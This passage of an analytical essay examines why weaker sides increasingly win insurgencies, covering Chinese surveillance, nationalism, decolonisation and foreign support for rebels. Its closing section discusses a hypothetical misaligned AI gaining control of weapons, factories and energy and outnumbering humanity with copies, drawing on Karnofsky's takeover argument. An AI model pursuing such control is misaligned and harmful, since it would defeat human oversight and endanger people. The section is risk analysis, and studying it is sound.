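The gap in prisoners had closed by 2017. Xu suggests that the police may have already jailed most of the dissidents, or that people may have learned to hide. Welfare spending also grew more slowly in the counties with surveillance. Xu argues that a dictatorship that can't tell its committed opponents from everyone else has to buy general goodwill, while one with better information can arrest the opponents and save the money.

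Surveillance also seems to reduce protest. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues found that local governments in China bought more facial recognition after unrest, and that these purchases reduced later unrest. *Limited Deterrence, Strong Preemption*, a conference paper from August 2026, separates the effect of cameras from that of facial recognition software. It uses 8.2 million street images to map cameras and compares the map with 136,330 protests. Cities with more facial recognition had fewer protests, especially if they also had many cameras. Cameras without facial recognition made no reliable difference to a city's total number of protests. They suppressed protests within 200 meters in the most heavily monitored places, but some of those protests may have moved a little further away. These results fit the idea that people mind being identified more than being filmed, though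 cities that buy the software may also have more police and informers, which could explain some of the difference.

In Cheung's interview *Minxin Pei* (2024), the political scientist Minxin Pei estimates that China has as many as 15 million informers, and argues that its control depends more on these people than on its machines. The Communist Party has cells in villages and workplaces, and a paid attendant patrols each "grid" of about 1,000 residents and reports problems through an app. Only about 3 percent of the reports from the largest group of informants are about known enemies such as dissidents. The rest are about trouble developing in society, the sort of thing Lyall and Wilson's captain learned on foot.

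Pei does think the technology makes China's police more effective than East Germany's were, since they can follow a phone from Beijing to Shanghai. But they closely watch less than 1 percent of the population, and the system cannot foresee a threat from someone not yet on a list. The protests against Covid lockdowns in late 2022 surprised the government. In *Does digital surveillance boost citizen compliance?*, Chen and Zhan also find that monitoring makes Chinese citizens more compliant in everyday matters, but that the effect weakens as they get used to it.

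The Chinese government used digital identification on a much larger scale in Xinjiang, where it faced both violent attacks and peaceful dissent from Uyghurs. According to police documents leaked in 2019, a data platform flagged 24,412 people in the south of the region as suspicious in a single week of June 2017, and the authorities sent 15,683 of them to internment camps. China said the camps were vocational training centers and the documents were fabricated. Detention on this scale is closer to collective punishment than to the selective punishment that Lyall and Wilson thought wins wars, but it did suppress open resistance.

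Even there, the government sent more than a million officials to visit Uyghur families and often to stay in their homes. It had courts, schools, employers and a party organization in every district before it had the software. Foreign armies and weak governments fighting rebels in remote provinces rarely have any of these. Phones and drones have helped these forces find individuals, sometimes with large effects on violence for months or years, but no such army or government has yet used sensors to gain lasting control of a population that would not cooperate.

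## Nationalism and resistance to foreign rule

An army can use phones and drones to find people, but not to make a hostile population cooperate. Nationalism, the belief that rulers should come from the people they rule, is a common explanation for such hostility. If this belief spread after 1800, conquerors would have gone from facing scattered opponents to facing whole populations that wanted them gone.

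### Four ways nationalism could make conquest harder

Nationalism could hurt a foreign ruler in several ways, and each predicts something different:

| Effect | How it works | What it predicts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| More recruits | People join the rebels even if the occupier has never harmed them personally | Rebels replace their losses quickly |
| Longer endurance | People accept suffering for the sake of a state they may not live to see | Rebels give up only after heavier losses |
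| Fewer collaborators | Working for the foreigner comes to look like treason | The occupier gets less information and fewer local soldiers |
| Unity | Clans, regions and religions put the common enemy ahead of their quarrels | The occupier can't turn one group against another |

A rebellion can have some of these advantages without the others. When much of Britain's Bengal army mutinied in 1857, the Indian rebels had plenty of recruits, but Sikh and Gurkha soldiers helped the British defeat them.

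France lost the Algerian war of independence even though many Algerians fought on its side. By 1960 well over 100,000 Algerian Muslims were serving with the French, several times as many as the FLN had under arms inside the country. The FLN's great strength was endurance, which may have owed as much to having more at stake than France as to nationalism.

### How the idea spread

Nationalism is a natural candidate for explaining why weaker sides have won more asymmetric wars since 1800, because beliefs can spread while obstacles such as mountains stay the same. In *Imagined Communities* (1983), Benedict Anderson argued that newspapers and novels in everyday languages let people who would never meet think of themselves as one nation. Schools taught national history, and elections gave politicians a reason to appeal to the nation. A villager who had thought of himself as a member of a clan or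 a subject of a sultan might have grandchildren who thought of themselves as Algerians.

Lyall and Wilson also associate nationalist insurgencies with mass literacy and other twentieth-century developments. But most Algerian Muslims could not read when the FLN began its revolt in 1954, so mass literacy can't have been essential. Educated leaders and radio broadcasts may have been enough.

The best long-run data on this change come from Wimmer and Min's *From Empire to Nation-State* (2006), a study of when wars break out. Wimmer and Min used the borders of 2001 and traced each territory back to 1816, recording what kind of state governed it and which wars took place there. A revolt against British rule in what is now Kenya is therefore recorded under Kenya. Most datasets list only independent states, so they have no separate entry for a colony until it leaves the empire.

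A territory counts here as a nation-state once it controls its own foreign policy and has a constitution that makes a nation of equal citizens the source of authority. By this definition, the United States became one only after it abolished slavery. In 1816 only Britain and France qualified, and empires ruled about half of the world's land. By 2001 nation-states covered nearly all of it. They had appeared in six waves, each after a major empire weakened or broke up, from the Spanish empire in the early nineteenth century to the Soviet Union in the 1990s.

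Wimmer and Min counted 484 wars, of which 77 were wars of conquest, 111 were other wars between states and 296 were civil wars, including 109 wars of secession. War was more than twice as common in the years around the creation of a nation-state as it was several decades earlier or later. Wars of secession peaked just before the nation-state was created, and other civil wars peaked just after. At their peak, these other civil wars broke out in nearly 2 percent of territories a year, up from an average of 0.4 percent in the long period before the nation-state was created. Wimmer and Min argue that this second peak occurs because new governments tend to favor the largest ethnic group, which gives minorities a reason to rebel.

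Part of the peak in secessionist wars follows from how Wimmer and Min date the creation of a nation-state. When rebels win independence, a nation-state usually appears soon afterwards, so their war falls just before its creation. A failed revolt may have no such date near it. The second peak doesn't have this problem. Not every change of rule required a war, and Wimmer and Min cite research showing that only about a quarter of territorial changes between 1816 and 1980 involved violence.

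The study is good evidence that the shift from empires to nation-states caused wars, but it provides little evidence about who won them, and it treats the spread of nationalism as given. In *Waves of War*, Wimmer calls the long-run change in what people fight over the "ethno-nationalization of war". That change would help explain the rise in weak-side victories only if nationalist rebels are also harder to defeat.

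### Foreign occupiers in the insurgency data

No polls measured villagers' national feelings in 1850, so Lyall and Wilson tested the role of nationalism indirectly, by looking at whether the government fighting the insurgents was a foreign occupier. If nationalism matters, occupiers should do worse than governments fighting in their own country, and their disadvantage should grow as nationalism spreads.

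From 1918 to 2005, a foreign occupier's chance of winning was about 59 percent lower than that of a home government in otherwise similar circumstances (95 percent interval, 27 to 86 percent). If the home government had a 50 percent chance, the occupier would have had about 20 percent. Lyall and Wilson found no such disadvantage before 1918. The disadvantage seems to have been larger after 1945, since in their regressions an occupier's odds of a better result were about a quarter of a home government's for 1918–2005 and about a sixth for 1945–2005.

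The nationalism explanation predicts this pattern, but the contrast with the earlier period is uncertain. The estimate for the years before 1918 is so imprecise that occupiers could have been at just as great a disadvantage then as later. By a rough calculation from the published figures, chance alone would produce a difference this large between the two periods about one time in six.

The result also loses statistical significance when Lyall and Wilson adjust for countries with unusually good or bad records. They picked these based on how well the countries had done, and those with bad records include Portugal, Japan and Germany, which fought many of their insurgencies as occupiers. Adjusting for them therefore removes some of the effect the test is supposed to measure, so the loss of significance is limited evidence against the result.

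Nationalism's part in an occupier's defeat is hard to isolate because an occupier differs from a home government in many ways besides nationality. Its soldiers can leave, its officials may not speak the language, and people who help it have to wonder what will happen to them once it goes. Any of these could make an occupier lose even if nobody cared about the nation.

The measure also misses strong nationalism in many places. Ethiopia's government was a home government in Eritrea by the map, but Eritrean rebels regarded it as foreign. An occupation in 1880 also gets the same score as one in 1950, whatever the local people believed. Lyall and Wilson call the measure "somewhat crude" and note that national feeling partly depends on how the war goes. For example, an army that burns villages can turn villagers into nationalists.

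If national feeling kept growing after 1918 and hurt every government, governments' results should have worsened from decade to decade, even after adjusting for vehicles and the other measured causes. Lyall and Wilson tested this by adding a separate marker for each decade, and none had a statistically significant effect. This counts a little against nationalism as a steadily growing force, although each decade contains so few wars that the test could easily miss a gradual change.

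### Resistance before nationalism

MacDonald rejects the idea that governments began to lose because rebels became more motivated. Some nineteenth-century rebels were also determined, such as the Murids who fought Russia. The Dutch invaded the sultanate of Aceh, in Sumatra, in 1873 and needed about 30 years to subdue it. The Murids and the Acehnese fought mainly for their religion and their own rulers rather than for modern nationalism.

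They also lost, in Aceh partly because the Dutch won over local chiefs and used them against the religious leaders who kept the war going. If nationalism changed anything, it may have made such chiefs harder for an empire to find.

MacDonald's own explanation, that colonial rule became less profitable and less legitimate, overlaps with nationalism, because one reason colonial rule lost legitimacy was that more people thought foreigners had no right to govern them. His argument works well against the claim that nationalism made rebels braver, but not against the claim that it deprived empires of local helpers.

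In *The Logic of Violence in Civil War* (2006), Stathis Kalyvas raises a different doubt, arguing that much of the violence in civil wars comes from local and private quarrels, such as family feuds, and that people inform on their neighbors to settle them. Villagers also tend to cooperate with whichever side controls their village. During the German occupation of Greece, some Greeks joined the German-armed Security Battalions because communist-led partisans had killed their relatives.

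If Kalyvas is right, apparent loyalty to the nation may often result from guerrilla control rather than cause it. But private quarrels occur in every century, so they can't explain why outcomes changed. They also don't explain why the village had a guerrilla organization in the first place. A farmer may denounce his cousin over a field to a commander who is fighting for independence.

Nationalism may also have been as much a result of weakening empires as a cause. In *Imperial Rule and the Politics of Nationalism* (2013), Adria Lawrence found that nationalist movements did not arise everywhere in the French colonies and were hard to organize under an authoritarian colonial state. Many leaders in the colonies first asked for equal rights within the empire and turned to independence when France refused. Mass nationalist protest tended to come after a crisis had disrupted French rule. On this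 account, France helped create the nationalism it later fought, and a different policy might have produced less of it.

### Collaboration in occupied France

After France's defeat in the summer of 1940, Marshal Philippe Pétain's government, based in Vichy, chose to collaborate with Germany, even though conditions in France should have favored nationalist resistance. The French could read, their schools had taught patriotism for decades, and most families had someone who had fought the Germans in the First World War.

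*Nationalism, Collaboration, and Resistance* (Kocher, Lawrence and Monteiro, 2018) argues that nationalism can't explain the choice between collaboration and resistance, because both sides included fervent nationalists. Vichy could have continued the war in 1940, and it had later chances to break with Germany. Its right-wing leaders expected Germany to win and saw the French left as the greater threat. Collaboration gave them a chance to suppress the left and rebuild France as they thought it should be. Charles de Gaulle, also a nationalist, went to London and fought on.

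The Vichy government still cared about French sovereignty. Its counter-intelligence service arrested about 2,000 German spies between 1940 and 1942 and executed several dozen of them, according to a Reviews in History review of Simon Kitson's work. A conference paper, *Comparative Perspectives on Patriotism under Occupation in the Second World War*, describes disputes over what counted as patriotic in the Netherlands, Denmark and Thailand.

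National pride could even lead people to collaborate. Pétain was a hero because he had commanded the French army at Verdun in 1916. The army rotated its regiments through the battle, and 53 percent of the line regiments happened to serve there under him. *Heroes and Villains* (2023), by Julia Cagé and colleagues, compares the home towns of these regiments with those of the others. The two groups were similar before the war. In 1940–44, the towns linked to Pétain produced 7 percent more collaborators per person, based on a French intelligence list of 95,314 names.

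The effect is small in absolute terms. The list covers about 24 in every 10,000 people, so a 7 percent increase adds fewer than two collaborators per 10,000. But it is good evidence that a patriotic memory can make people more likely to collaborate with an occupier, because the towns did not choose which general their soldiers served under.

The same war had the opposite effect on other people. Nalewajko (2025), in *Allies of the Weak*, found that higher military deaths in the First World War led more people to enlist in the Resistance in the Second. This is the best reply to the French case, though grief or hatred of Germany may have motivated these people as much as any belief about who should rule. Together, the two studies suggest that the memory of a national war made people readier to act, but that other things determined which side they took.

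Whether people resisted may have depended partly on who governed them. Germany ran northern and western France through a military administration and at first left the rest to Vichy. If people mainly objected to foreign rulers, they should have resisted less under French officials. Ferwerda and Miller (2014), in *Political Devolution and Resistance to Foreign Rule*, compared towns close to the line between the two zones and concluded that there was less resistance on the Vichy side. Kocher and Monteiro objected in *Lines of Demarcation* (2016) that the Germans had drawn the line to keep important railways, which the Resistance had good reason to sabotage, so the difference may reflect the location of the railways.

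Defenders of the nationalism explanation can also point out that resistance looked hopeless in 1940. Germany had beaten the French army in six weeks and held well over a million French prisoners. The Resistance grew after Germany began to lose and started to conscript French workers. This reply is fair, but it makes nationalism one condition among several, since no one could have predicted what the French would do from their strong nationalism alone.

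### Governments that lost at home

The great powers' success rate against insurgents was about 80 percent before the First World War and later fell by 41 percentage points. The rate for other states, many of which were fighting at home, fell by 47 points. If resistance to foreigners were the main cause of the trend, governments fighting in their own countries should have kept most of their old advantage.

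Lyall and Wilson's estimate for occupiers gives a rough idea of how much foreign rule could explain. Governments as a whole won about 35 percent of their wars after 1917. If occupiers fought half of those wars and had a 59 percent lower chance of winning, home governments would have won about 50 percent of theirs and occupiers about 20 percent. If occupiers fought only a third of the wars, home governments would have won about 44 percent. In both cases, home governments would still have done at least 30 points worse than before the war. Even with the largest effect the interval allows, and occupiers fighting half the wars, home governments would have won only about 61 percent.

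The usual reply is that nationalism also hurts governments at home. Many new states contained peoples who did not want to belong to them, and Wimmer and Min found that civil wars peaked after nation-states were created, which fits this account. To a Bengali in East Pakistan in 1971, the government in West Pakistan could seem as foreign as the British had. If so, Lyall and Wilson's comparison understates the effect of nationalism, because some of the governments fighting at home were also fighting nationalists.

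But few separatist movements outside the European colonial empires have won independence by war since 1945. If nationalism were what made rebels hard to beat, separatists should have a much better record. Bangladesh needed an Indian invasion, and Eritrea needed 30 years and the collapse of the Ethiopian government. Nigeria crushed Biafra, and Sri Lanka eventually crushed the Tamil Tigers. Separatists more often get autonomy or a long stalemate, which suggests that nationalism helps a movement survive more than it helps it win.

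Other governments lost to rebels of their own nationality, as in Cuba in 1959 and Nicaragua in 1979. Those rebels accused the rulers of serving the United States, so nationalism probably won them some support. But nearly all modern rebel movements claim to speak for the nation, and so do most of the governments they fight, so nationalism can't explain much about which side wins.

Nationalism may therefore explain why foreign rulers came to do worse than home governments, especially if it left them with fewer collaborators. But it is unlikely to be the main cause of the whole trend, because most of the fall in governments' success rate would remain even if occupiers had done as well as other governments.

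## The end of colonial empires and the growth of outside support

A colonial government that ran short of local helpers had usually lost other advantages too. By the 1950s many voters at home no longer cared about the empire, and both superpowers wanted it to end. MacDonald argues that governments began to lose to insurgents because of these political changes, and that the fighting itself did not fundamentally change.

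### Four advantages that empires lost

MacDonald's argument compares the political position of colonial governments in the two centuries:

| | Nineteenth century | Twentieth century |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Other powers | Mostly tolerated colonial wars | Hostile superpowers |
| Support at home | Strong political will | Apathetic publics |
| Local allies | Easy to find | Increasingly scarce |
| Choice of battles | Wide | Narrow |

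The nineteenth-century advantages gave an empire time and resources, so an early defeat rarely settled anything.

Governments became much less willing to accept colonial rule between the 1880s and 1960. At the Berlin conference of 1884–85, European governments agreed on rules for claiming African territory without inviting any African rulers. In 1949 the United States threatened to cut off aid to the Netherlands over its war in Indonesia, and the Dutch gave up the colony that December. In 1960 the United Nations General Assembly voted 89 to none, with nine abstentions, to call for an end to colonialism.

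Local allies did much of the fighting in the earlier period. In one of MacDonald's examples, Indians made up 80 to 90 percent of the army of the East India Company, the British trading company that ruled much of India until 1858. They cost less than British soldiers, and their deaths caused little political trouble in London. Britain also sent Indian troops to fight in China, Africa and Iraq. When it used them in Indonesia in 1945–46, Indian nationalists protested that Indians were helping to restore Dutch rule. Britain lost control of most of its Indian troops when India became independent in 1947.

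Because empires could choose their battles, they could lose a war and come back later. Britain abandoned Sudan in 1885 after the forces of the Mahdi, a religious leader, took Khartoum, but reconquered it in the late 1890s. It also gave up the Transvaal after losing the first Boer War, then conquered it in the second. Arreguín-Toft's list records a failure and then a victory for the stronger side in both places. No European empire managed such a comeback after 1945.

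The claim about local allies is the weakest of the four. France still had many Algerian Muslim soldiers in 1960, and Portugal recruited many of its soldiers in Angola and Mozambique. Empires could still pay people to fight, but they may have found it harder to get chiefs, officials and teachers to govern for them, especially once people expected the empire to leave. That would fit MacDonald's argument, but this loss of cooperation is much harder to measure than the number of soldiers.

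### Colonial wars and other wars counted separately

MacDonald's statistical finding that governments lost to colonial insurgencies significantly more often after 1918 does not show how much of the overall trend these wars account for. Arreguín-Toft's 2001 appendix allows a rough estimate. The table treats a war as colonial if the strong side was a western European state fighting to take or keep territory outside Europe. It counts Cyprus as colonial but not Ireland.

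| Wars that began | Colonial wars the strong side did not win | Other wars the strong side did not win |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before 1918 | 8 of 66 (12%) | 17 of 58 (29%) |
| 1918–44 | 2 of 9 (22%) | 4 of 12 (33%) |
| From 1945 | 10 of 13 (77%) | 16 of 38 (42%) |

Colonial powers went from winning almost nine wars in ten to losing more than three in four. Of the 23 wars since 1950 that the stronger side failed to win, eight were independence wars against Britain, France or Portugal. Colonial powers won only one war that began in that period, Britain's in Kenya.

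If colonial powers had still failed only 12 percent of the time after 1945, they would have lost one or two of these 13 wars, and the failure rate for all wars since 1945 would have been about 34 percent instead of 51 percent. The rate before 1918 was 20 percent, so colonial wars account for slightly more than half of the rise on this list. That is a bigger share than similar rough calculations gave for opposite strategies or mechanized armies.

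By this count, colonial wars account for much of the rise in weaker-side victories, but that doesn't explain why empires started losing these wars. Mack could say that empires had too little at stake, and others could point to nationalism among the colonized. MacDonald's answer has the advantage of explaining why several empires with different armies and political systems, including democratic Britain and the Portuguese dictatorship, lost their colonies within 30 years of each other.

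Even the colonial victories after 1945 fit his account, because the empires still had to leave. The strong side won in Madagascar, Malaya and Kenya, but all three were independent by the end of 1963. Britain defeated the Malayan communists partly by promising independence to their opponents.

Between the world wars, colonial powers still defeated rebels in Iraq, Syria, Libya and Morocco. Their two failures were against Turkey and Thailand, which had regular armies. The period's nine wars are a small sample, but they suggest that empires lost their old advantages mainly during and after the Second World War. They are also evidence against the idea that armies lost their ability to defeat rebels as soon as mechanized warfare began in the First World War.

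### Whether the decline survives without the colonies

When colonial wars are excluded, the strong side's failure rate rises from 29 percent before 1918 to 42 percent from 1945 on. Chance alone would produce a difference this large about one time in five. When wars between states are excluded too, the rate rises more, from 27 percent before 1918 (11 of 41 wars) to 47 percent since 1950 (9 of 19), but this sample is also too small to rule out chance.

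Lyall and Wilson's larger dataset provides better evidence of a decline outside the colonies. In it, both great powers and other states did much worse against insurgents after the First World War. Some of the other states, such as Portugal and the Netherlands, had colonies, but many were fighting at home.

Lyall and Wilson found that governments facing insurgencies that began in the first two years after independence from colonial rule did no worse than others. Newly independent states were often weak, but this result makes it less likely that the rise in government defeats comes mainly from the chaos immediately after independence. The test doesn't cover states that stayed weak for decades.

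### The two wars in Afghanistan

The loss of MacDonald's four advantages might explain why the Soviet Union and the United States failed in Afghanistan. The declining profits and legitimacy of colonial rule can't directly explain these failures, because neither country wanted Afghanistan as a colony.

The end of colonial empires and the growth of outside support explain the Soviet failure in Afghanistan fairly well. The United States, Saudi Arabia and Pakistan supported the mujahideen. Within weeks of the invasion, the UN General Assembly called for foreign troops to leave. The Afghan army lost much of its strength to desertion. The Soviet government could suppress criticism of the war at home, but Mikhail Gorbachev, who took power in 1985, wanted to withdraw.

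The American war in Afghanistan fits this explanation much less well. No rival great power gave the Taliban nearly as much military aid as the United States had given the mujahideen. The UN Security Council authorized the international force, dozens of countries sent troops, and the Afghan government had about 300,000 soldiers and police on paper. American voters let the war continue for almost 20 years. The United States therefore failed despite having some of the same advantages as a nineteenth-century empire.

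MacDonald's supporters could fairly reply that in 2021 the Afghan allies were numerous but unreliable, and that many gave up when the Americans left. But if a government with hundreds of thousands of local soldiers can count as lacking local allies, almost any defeat would fit the theory. The Taliban's refuge in Pakistan also helps explain the outcome, because American ground troops could not follow them there for fear of a wider war.

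### Money, weapons and refuge

Foreign governments help rebels mainly by giving them money, weapons and training, or by letting them use territory across the border. *Trends in Outside Support for Insurgent Movements*, by Byman, Chalk and colleagues, distinguishes help that lets rebels survive a government offensive or a loss of popular support from help that contributes much less to success.

Lyall and Wilson give each insurgency one point if it received military or economic aid and another if it could use a neighboring country as a refuge. From 1918 to 2005, a government facing rebels with both had an estimated 87 percent lower chance of winning than one facing rebels with neither (95 percent interval, 52 to 119 percent). For 1945–2005, the estimate is 68 percent.

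The upper bound of the first interval is impossible, as it is in two of Lyall and Wilson's estimates for mechanized armies. The 87 percent figure is also slightly higher than the underlying regression allows. In that regression, the odds of a government victory against rebels with both aid and refuge are about a fifth of the odds against unsupported rebels, so a government's chance of winning would fall from 50 percent to about 17 percent. That is still a larger effect than they found for mechanization in the same period.

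Outside support for rebels also hurt governments before 1918, so it can help explain why outcomes changed only if it became more common. Lyall and Wilson suggest that it may have, because the breakup of empires created more borders for rebels to hide behind and more governments with a reason to weaken their neighbors with little effort.

Suppose that governments won 80 percent of their wars when no rebels had outside support, and that half of all rebels then gained both aid and refuge. On Lyall and Wilson's estimate, governments would win about 44 percent of the wars against the supported rebels and about 62 percent overall. Outside support would then account for 18 points of the 45-point fall in governments' win rate. It probably contributed less than this, because some nineteenth-century rebels had foreign help and many later ones had only aid or only refuge.

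Lyall and Wilson's comparison of the two eras suggests that outside support explains only a small part of the change. Before adjusting for other factors, the odds of a government victory in the machine era were about 0.15 times those in the earlier era. After adjusting for outside support, foreign occupation and several other factors, the figure is 0.17. If rebels had started winning mainly because they had more help, the adjustment should have removed much more of the difference. However, adding good predictors to this kind of regression can make the remaining effects look larger, so the comparison may hide some of the contribution of outside support.

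### Record's case for outside support

In *Beating Goliath* (2009), the American defense scholar Jeffrey Record reviews eleven insurgent wars, from the American Revolution to Iraq, and concludes that foreign assistance correlates with insurgent success more consistently than any other factor. The American rebels had a French army and fleet at Yorktown in 1781, and the Vietnamese communists had Soviet and Chinese weapons.

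Record does not think foreign help is enough by itself. According to *The Proverbial Contest* (2007), a Small Wars Journal review of his book, he concludes that the stronger side usually wins, and that when it doesn't, the reason is almost always some combination of the weaker side's stronger will, better strategy and foreign help.

Record's choice of cases weakens his evidence, because his book is mainly about insurgencies that beat great powers. Even if most of these winners had foreign help, that would not show that the help caused their victories, because many losers may have had it too. Lyall and Wilson's dataset includes the losers, but it is not an independent check, because some of its information on outside support comes from Record's work.

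Reider (2014), in *External Support to Insurgencies*, argues even more strongly that outside support is usually decisive. He cites a study of 12 civil wars in the 1970s in which outsiders supported the rebels in 42 percent of the wars and 83 percent of the rebel victories, but those percentages represent only five wars and five of six victories. He also cites RAND's comparison of 30 insurgencies, in which "tangible support" perfectly predicted the outcome. But that measure covers the rebels' ability to replace people, weapons and money, which they may also obtain at home. It also comes close to measuring the outcome itself, because rebels who can replace their losses throughout a war have nearly avoided defeat already.

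The historian Christopher Lawrence (2016), in *Third-Party Insurgencies*, found no correlation at all. He compared 83 conflicts, almost all since the Second World War. Leaving out two for which the question of outside support did not apply, the results were:

| Outside support for the insurgents | Conflicts | Government side won | Insurgents won |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Little or none | 23 | 48% | 30% |
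| Some | 44 | 45% | 41% |
| Considerable | 14 | 64% | 36% |

There was still no correlation when he left out peacekeeping operations and other interventions, or when he looked only at insurgencies against foreign forces.

The two findings can both be right if rebels tend to get the most help when they face the strongest governments. A simple comparison would then make the help look useless. Lyall and Wilson adjust for a government's power and for whether it is an occupier, which should reduce this problem. They also count refuge separately from aid. But their 87 percent effect is probably an overestimate, because it is very large and another broad dataset shows no effect.

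### Whether patrons pick winners

A foreign government may prefer to support rebels who already look likely to win, because its money is limited and it would like the next government to owe it something. If governments choose this way, the correlation between foreign support and rebel victory overstates how much the support helps.

Patrons may also back struggling movements, which have more reason to ask for help than strong popular ones. Lawrence points out that a patron may want to disrupt an opponent or force concessions, and a rebellion can do either without winning.

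Cases in which a patron stopped helping for its own reasons, and not simply because the rebels were losing, are better evidence that support matters than a list of supported winners. Yugoslavia closed its border to the Greek communists in 1949, after they had sided with Stalin in his quarrel with the Yugoslav leader, Tito. The Greek government won soon afterwards, although Reider notes that the closure was not the only cause. In March 1975 Iran made a border agreement with Iraq and stopped supporting the Iraqi Kurds, whose rebellion collapsed within weeks.

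Governments have also tried to cut off outside support. In 1957–58 France closed Algeria's borders with Tunisia and Morocco with about 1,160 kilometers of electrified fence, mines and patrols. By one estimate, this reduced infiltration by as much as 90 percent. The barrier helped France win militarily, but France still left in 1962. In the 1970s Oman built a similar barrier against rebels supplied from South Yemen, and defeated them. Rhodesia laid a border minefield but did not patrol it properly, and the rebels kept crossing.

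France cut off the rebels' supplies in Algeria, but this did not give it a political reason to stay. Oman's ruler was fighting for his own country and had nowhere to withdraw to. This difference supports MacDonald's view over the view that outside supplies usually decide wars.

### The Cold War and how rebels fought

Rebels had more potential patrons during the Cold War than before it. Kalyvas and Balcells (2010), in *International System and Technologies of Rebellion*, argue that it changed how they fought as well as what they could buy. They divide 147 civil wars that began between 1944 and 2004 into three types, according to the weapons used in the first year:

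- **Irregular:** the government has heavy weapons, such as artillery and armored vehicles, and the rebels have only light ones. El Salvador is an example.
- **Conventional:** both sides have heavy weapons, as in Bosnia.
- **Symmetric nonconventional:** neither side has heavy weapons, as in Somalia, where militias fought each other after the state collapsed.

Irregular wars made up 66 percent of the civil wars that began during the Cold War but only 26 percent of those that began in 1991 or later. The share of conventional wars rose from 28 to 48 percent, and that of symmetric nonconventional wars from 6 to 26 percent.

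Kalyvas and Balcells think the Cold War produced a new and more effective kind of guerrilla movement, which they call robust insurgency. It depended on three things that reinforced each other. The Soviet Union and its allies supplied weapons and training. Through Marxism, educated activists came to believe that victory was possible, even inevitable, and worth great personal risk. Mao, Che Guevara and others explained how to build a disciplined party, take control of a rural area and govern it while fighting. Earlier guerrillas had mostly relied on local loyalties and rarely had such organization.

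After adjusting for other factors, about 84 percent of civil wars with Marxist rebels were irregular, compared with 46 percent of other civil wars. A 2025 article, *Ideology and Revolution in Civil Wars*, argues that revolutionary socialist rebels, despite their differences over doctrine, tended to adopt methods that made them better fighters.

The end of the Cold War provides another test of what happens when patrons leave. Kalyvas and Balcells looked at the irregular wars still going on at the time. Those in El Salvador, Guatemala, Nicaragua and Mozambique ended as a direct result of the Cold War's end, while those in Afghanistan, Angola and Somalia continued as other types of war. Marxist rebels fought on in Cambodia, Peru and Colombia, where they relied mainly on resources inside the country. This pattern is consistent with foreign support having kept many rebellions going. But belief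 in revolution collapsed in the same years, so the loss of money and weapons can't fully explain it.

### What this predicts for the trend

The Cold War began just as strong sides started losing more often, but it does not clearly explain the change because superpowers supported governments as well as rebels. Vadlamannati and de Soysa found that governments acting as superpower surrogates won the vast majority of their wars against rebels. They regard this as evidence against the claim that robust insurgency favored the rebels. However, superpowers may have supported governments they thought they could save, so the finding does not establish that their support caused the victories.

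Lyall and Wilson also found that, after adjusting for outside support, governments did slightly better in 1949–89 than in other years, though in most versions of the regression the difference could be due to chance. These results give little support to the idea that the Cold War was especially bad for governments.

Kalyvas and Balcells report that governments are more likely to win irregular wars than the other two types. This is compatible with Arreguín-Toft's claim that guerrilla warfare helps the weak, because rebels with tanks and artillery are usually much stronger to begin with than rebels who have to hide. Guerrilla warfare may be the best choice for a weak group and still fail most of the time. *Does Warfare Matter* (2017) gives the Taliban as an example of a force that resorted to guerrilla warfare because it was outmatched.

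After the Cold War, rebels may win a larger share of all civil wars, because more of those wars are between fairly equal forces. But guerrillas who face a much stronger government should do worse, because they have lost their richest patrons. Arreguín-Toft and Lyall and Wilson measured a rise in victories by these weaker rebels, so on this argument that rise should have stalled or reversed after 1991.

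The share of wars that rebels win outright has fallen since 2010, which fits the prediction that they would win less often after losing outside support, though the decline came late. Lyall and Wilson's comparison of decades gives no clear answer because it adjusts for outside support, which would hide any effect of losing it.

### Foreign backing since the Cold War

After 1991, rebels received less help from superpowers and more from neighboring states, refugees and communities abroad, according to research by Byman and colleagues that Kalyvas and Balcells cite. Most of the neighboring states were poor and offered little training. Islamist movements had some of the advantages Marxist movements once had, including foreign volunteers and a cause that crossed borders. Kalyvas and Balcells note this parallel but do not claim that Islamist movements took the place of Marxist ones.

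More capable patrons have since returned, and some of the rebels they support fight with heavy weapons. In January 2025, the M23 rebels captured Goma, the largest city in eastern Congo. UN experts had estimated in 2024 that 3,000 to 4,000 Rwandan soldiers were operating alongside the rebels, which Rwanda denied. In Sudan, the Rapid Support Forces took the city of El Fasher in October 2025 after a siege of about 18 months. UN experts had found credible the reports that weapons were reaching the group from the United Arab Emirates, which denied supplying any.

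These wars are closer to Kalyvas and Balcells's conventional type than to Mao's. A neighbor that sends troops, artillery or drones helps a weak side survive and also narrows the gap in power. If the gap narrows enough, a win by that side is no longer an example of the weak beating the strong.

Governments can also lose because their own patrons stop helping. Russian aircraft and Iranian-backed militias, including Hezbollah, rescued Bashar al-Assad in Syria after 2015. When rebels advanced in late 2024, Russia was busy with its war in Ukraine and Israel had badly weakened Hezbollah. Neither Russia nor Hezbollah sent enough help to save Assad, and much of his army fled without a fight.

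## Whether a materially superior AI would face the same pattern

Most of the causes discussed so far depend on a weakness of the stronger side, such as voters who tire of a war or officials who rely on local helpers. A misaligned AI, meaning one that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend and would reject, might lack many of these weaknesses. If it came to control more force and industry than its human opponents, they might succeed much less often than rebels have against modern states.

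The scenario is hypothetical because no AI system has an army or an industrial base of its own. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) points out that there is no scientific way to determine the odds of AI killing off humanity.

Strong sides have still won about half of asymmetric wars since 1945, and many of the wars they failed to win ended when they gave up and went home. Whether the history of guerrilla war is reassuring about AI therefore depends on whether an AI would ever have a reason to give up too. The Libertarian Institute's *The Sapper in the Sewer* (2022) describes Vietnam as a "technowar" run by managers and planners, and predicts that people facing AI-guided killing machines "will resist and perhaps overcome as they always have", although weaker sides have often lost.

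### How an AI could become the stronger side

Holden Karnofsky argued in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Cold Takes, 2022) that AI systems could outmatch humanity without being any smarter than people. His reason is that training an AI model takes far more computing than running it. He assumes that training the first human-level system takes 10^30 arithmetic operations and that running one copy takes 10^14 operations a second. The computers that trained it could then run about 300 million copies for a year.

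That is more than 100 times the number of people in the American armed forces, reserves included. Both of Karnofsky's inputs are rough guesses, so the total could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. Each copy can do only what a person could do at a computer, so to become the strong side in a war, the copies would have to gain control of weapons, factories and energy. Karnofsky expects people to hand over much of this control themselves, because letting AI run companies, robots and perhaps military drones will be profitable.

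Arreguín-Toft measures power as population times troops, which would not work for an AI opponent because its owner can start or stop copies at will. Steel, energy and working machines would be better measures.

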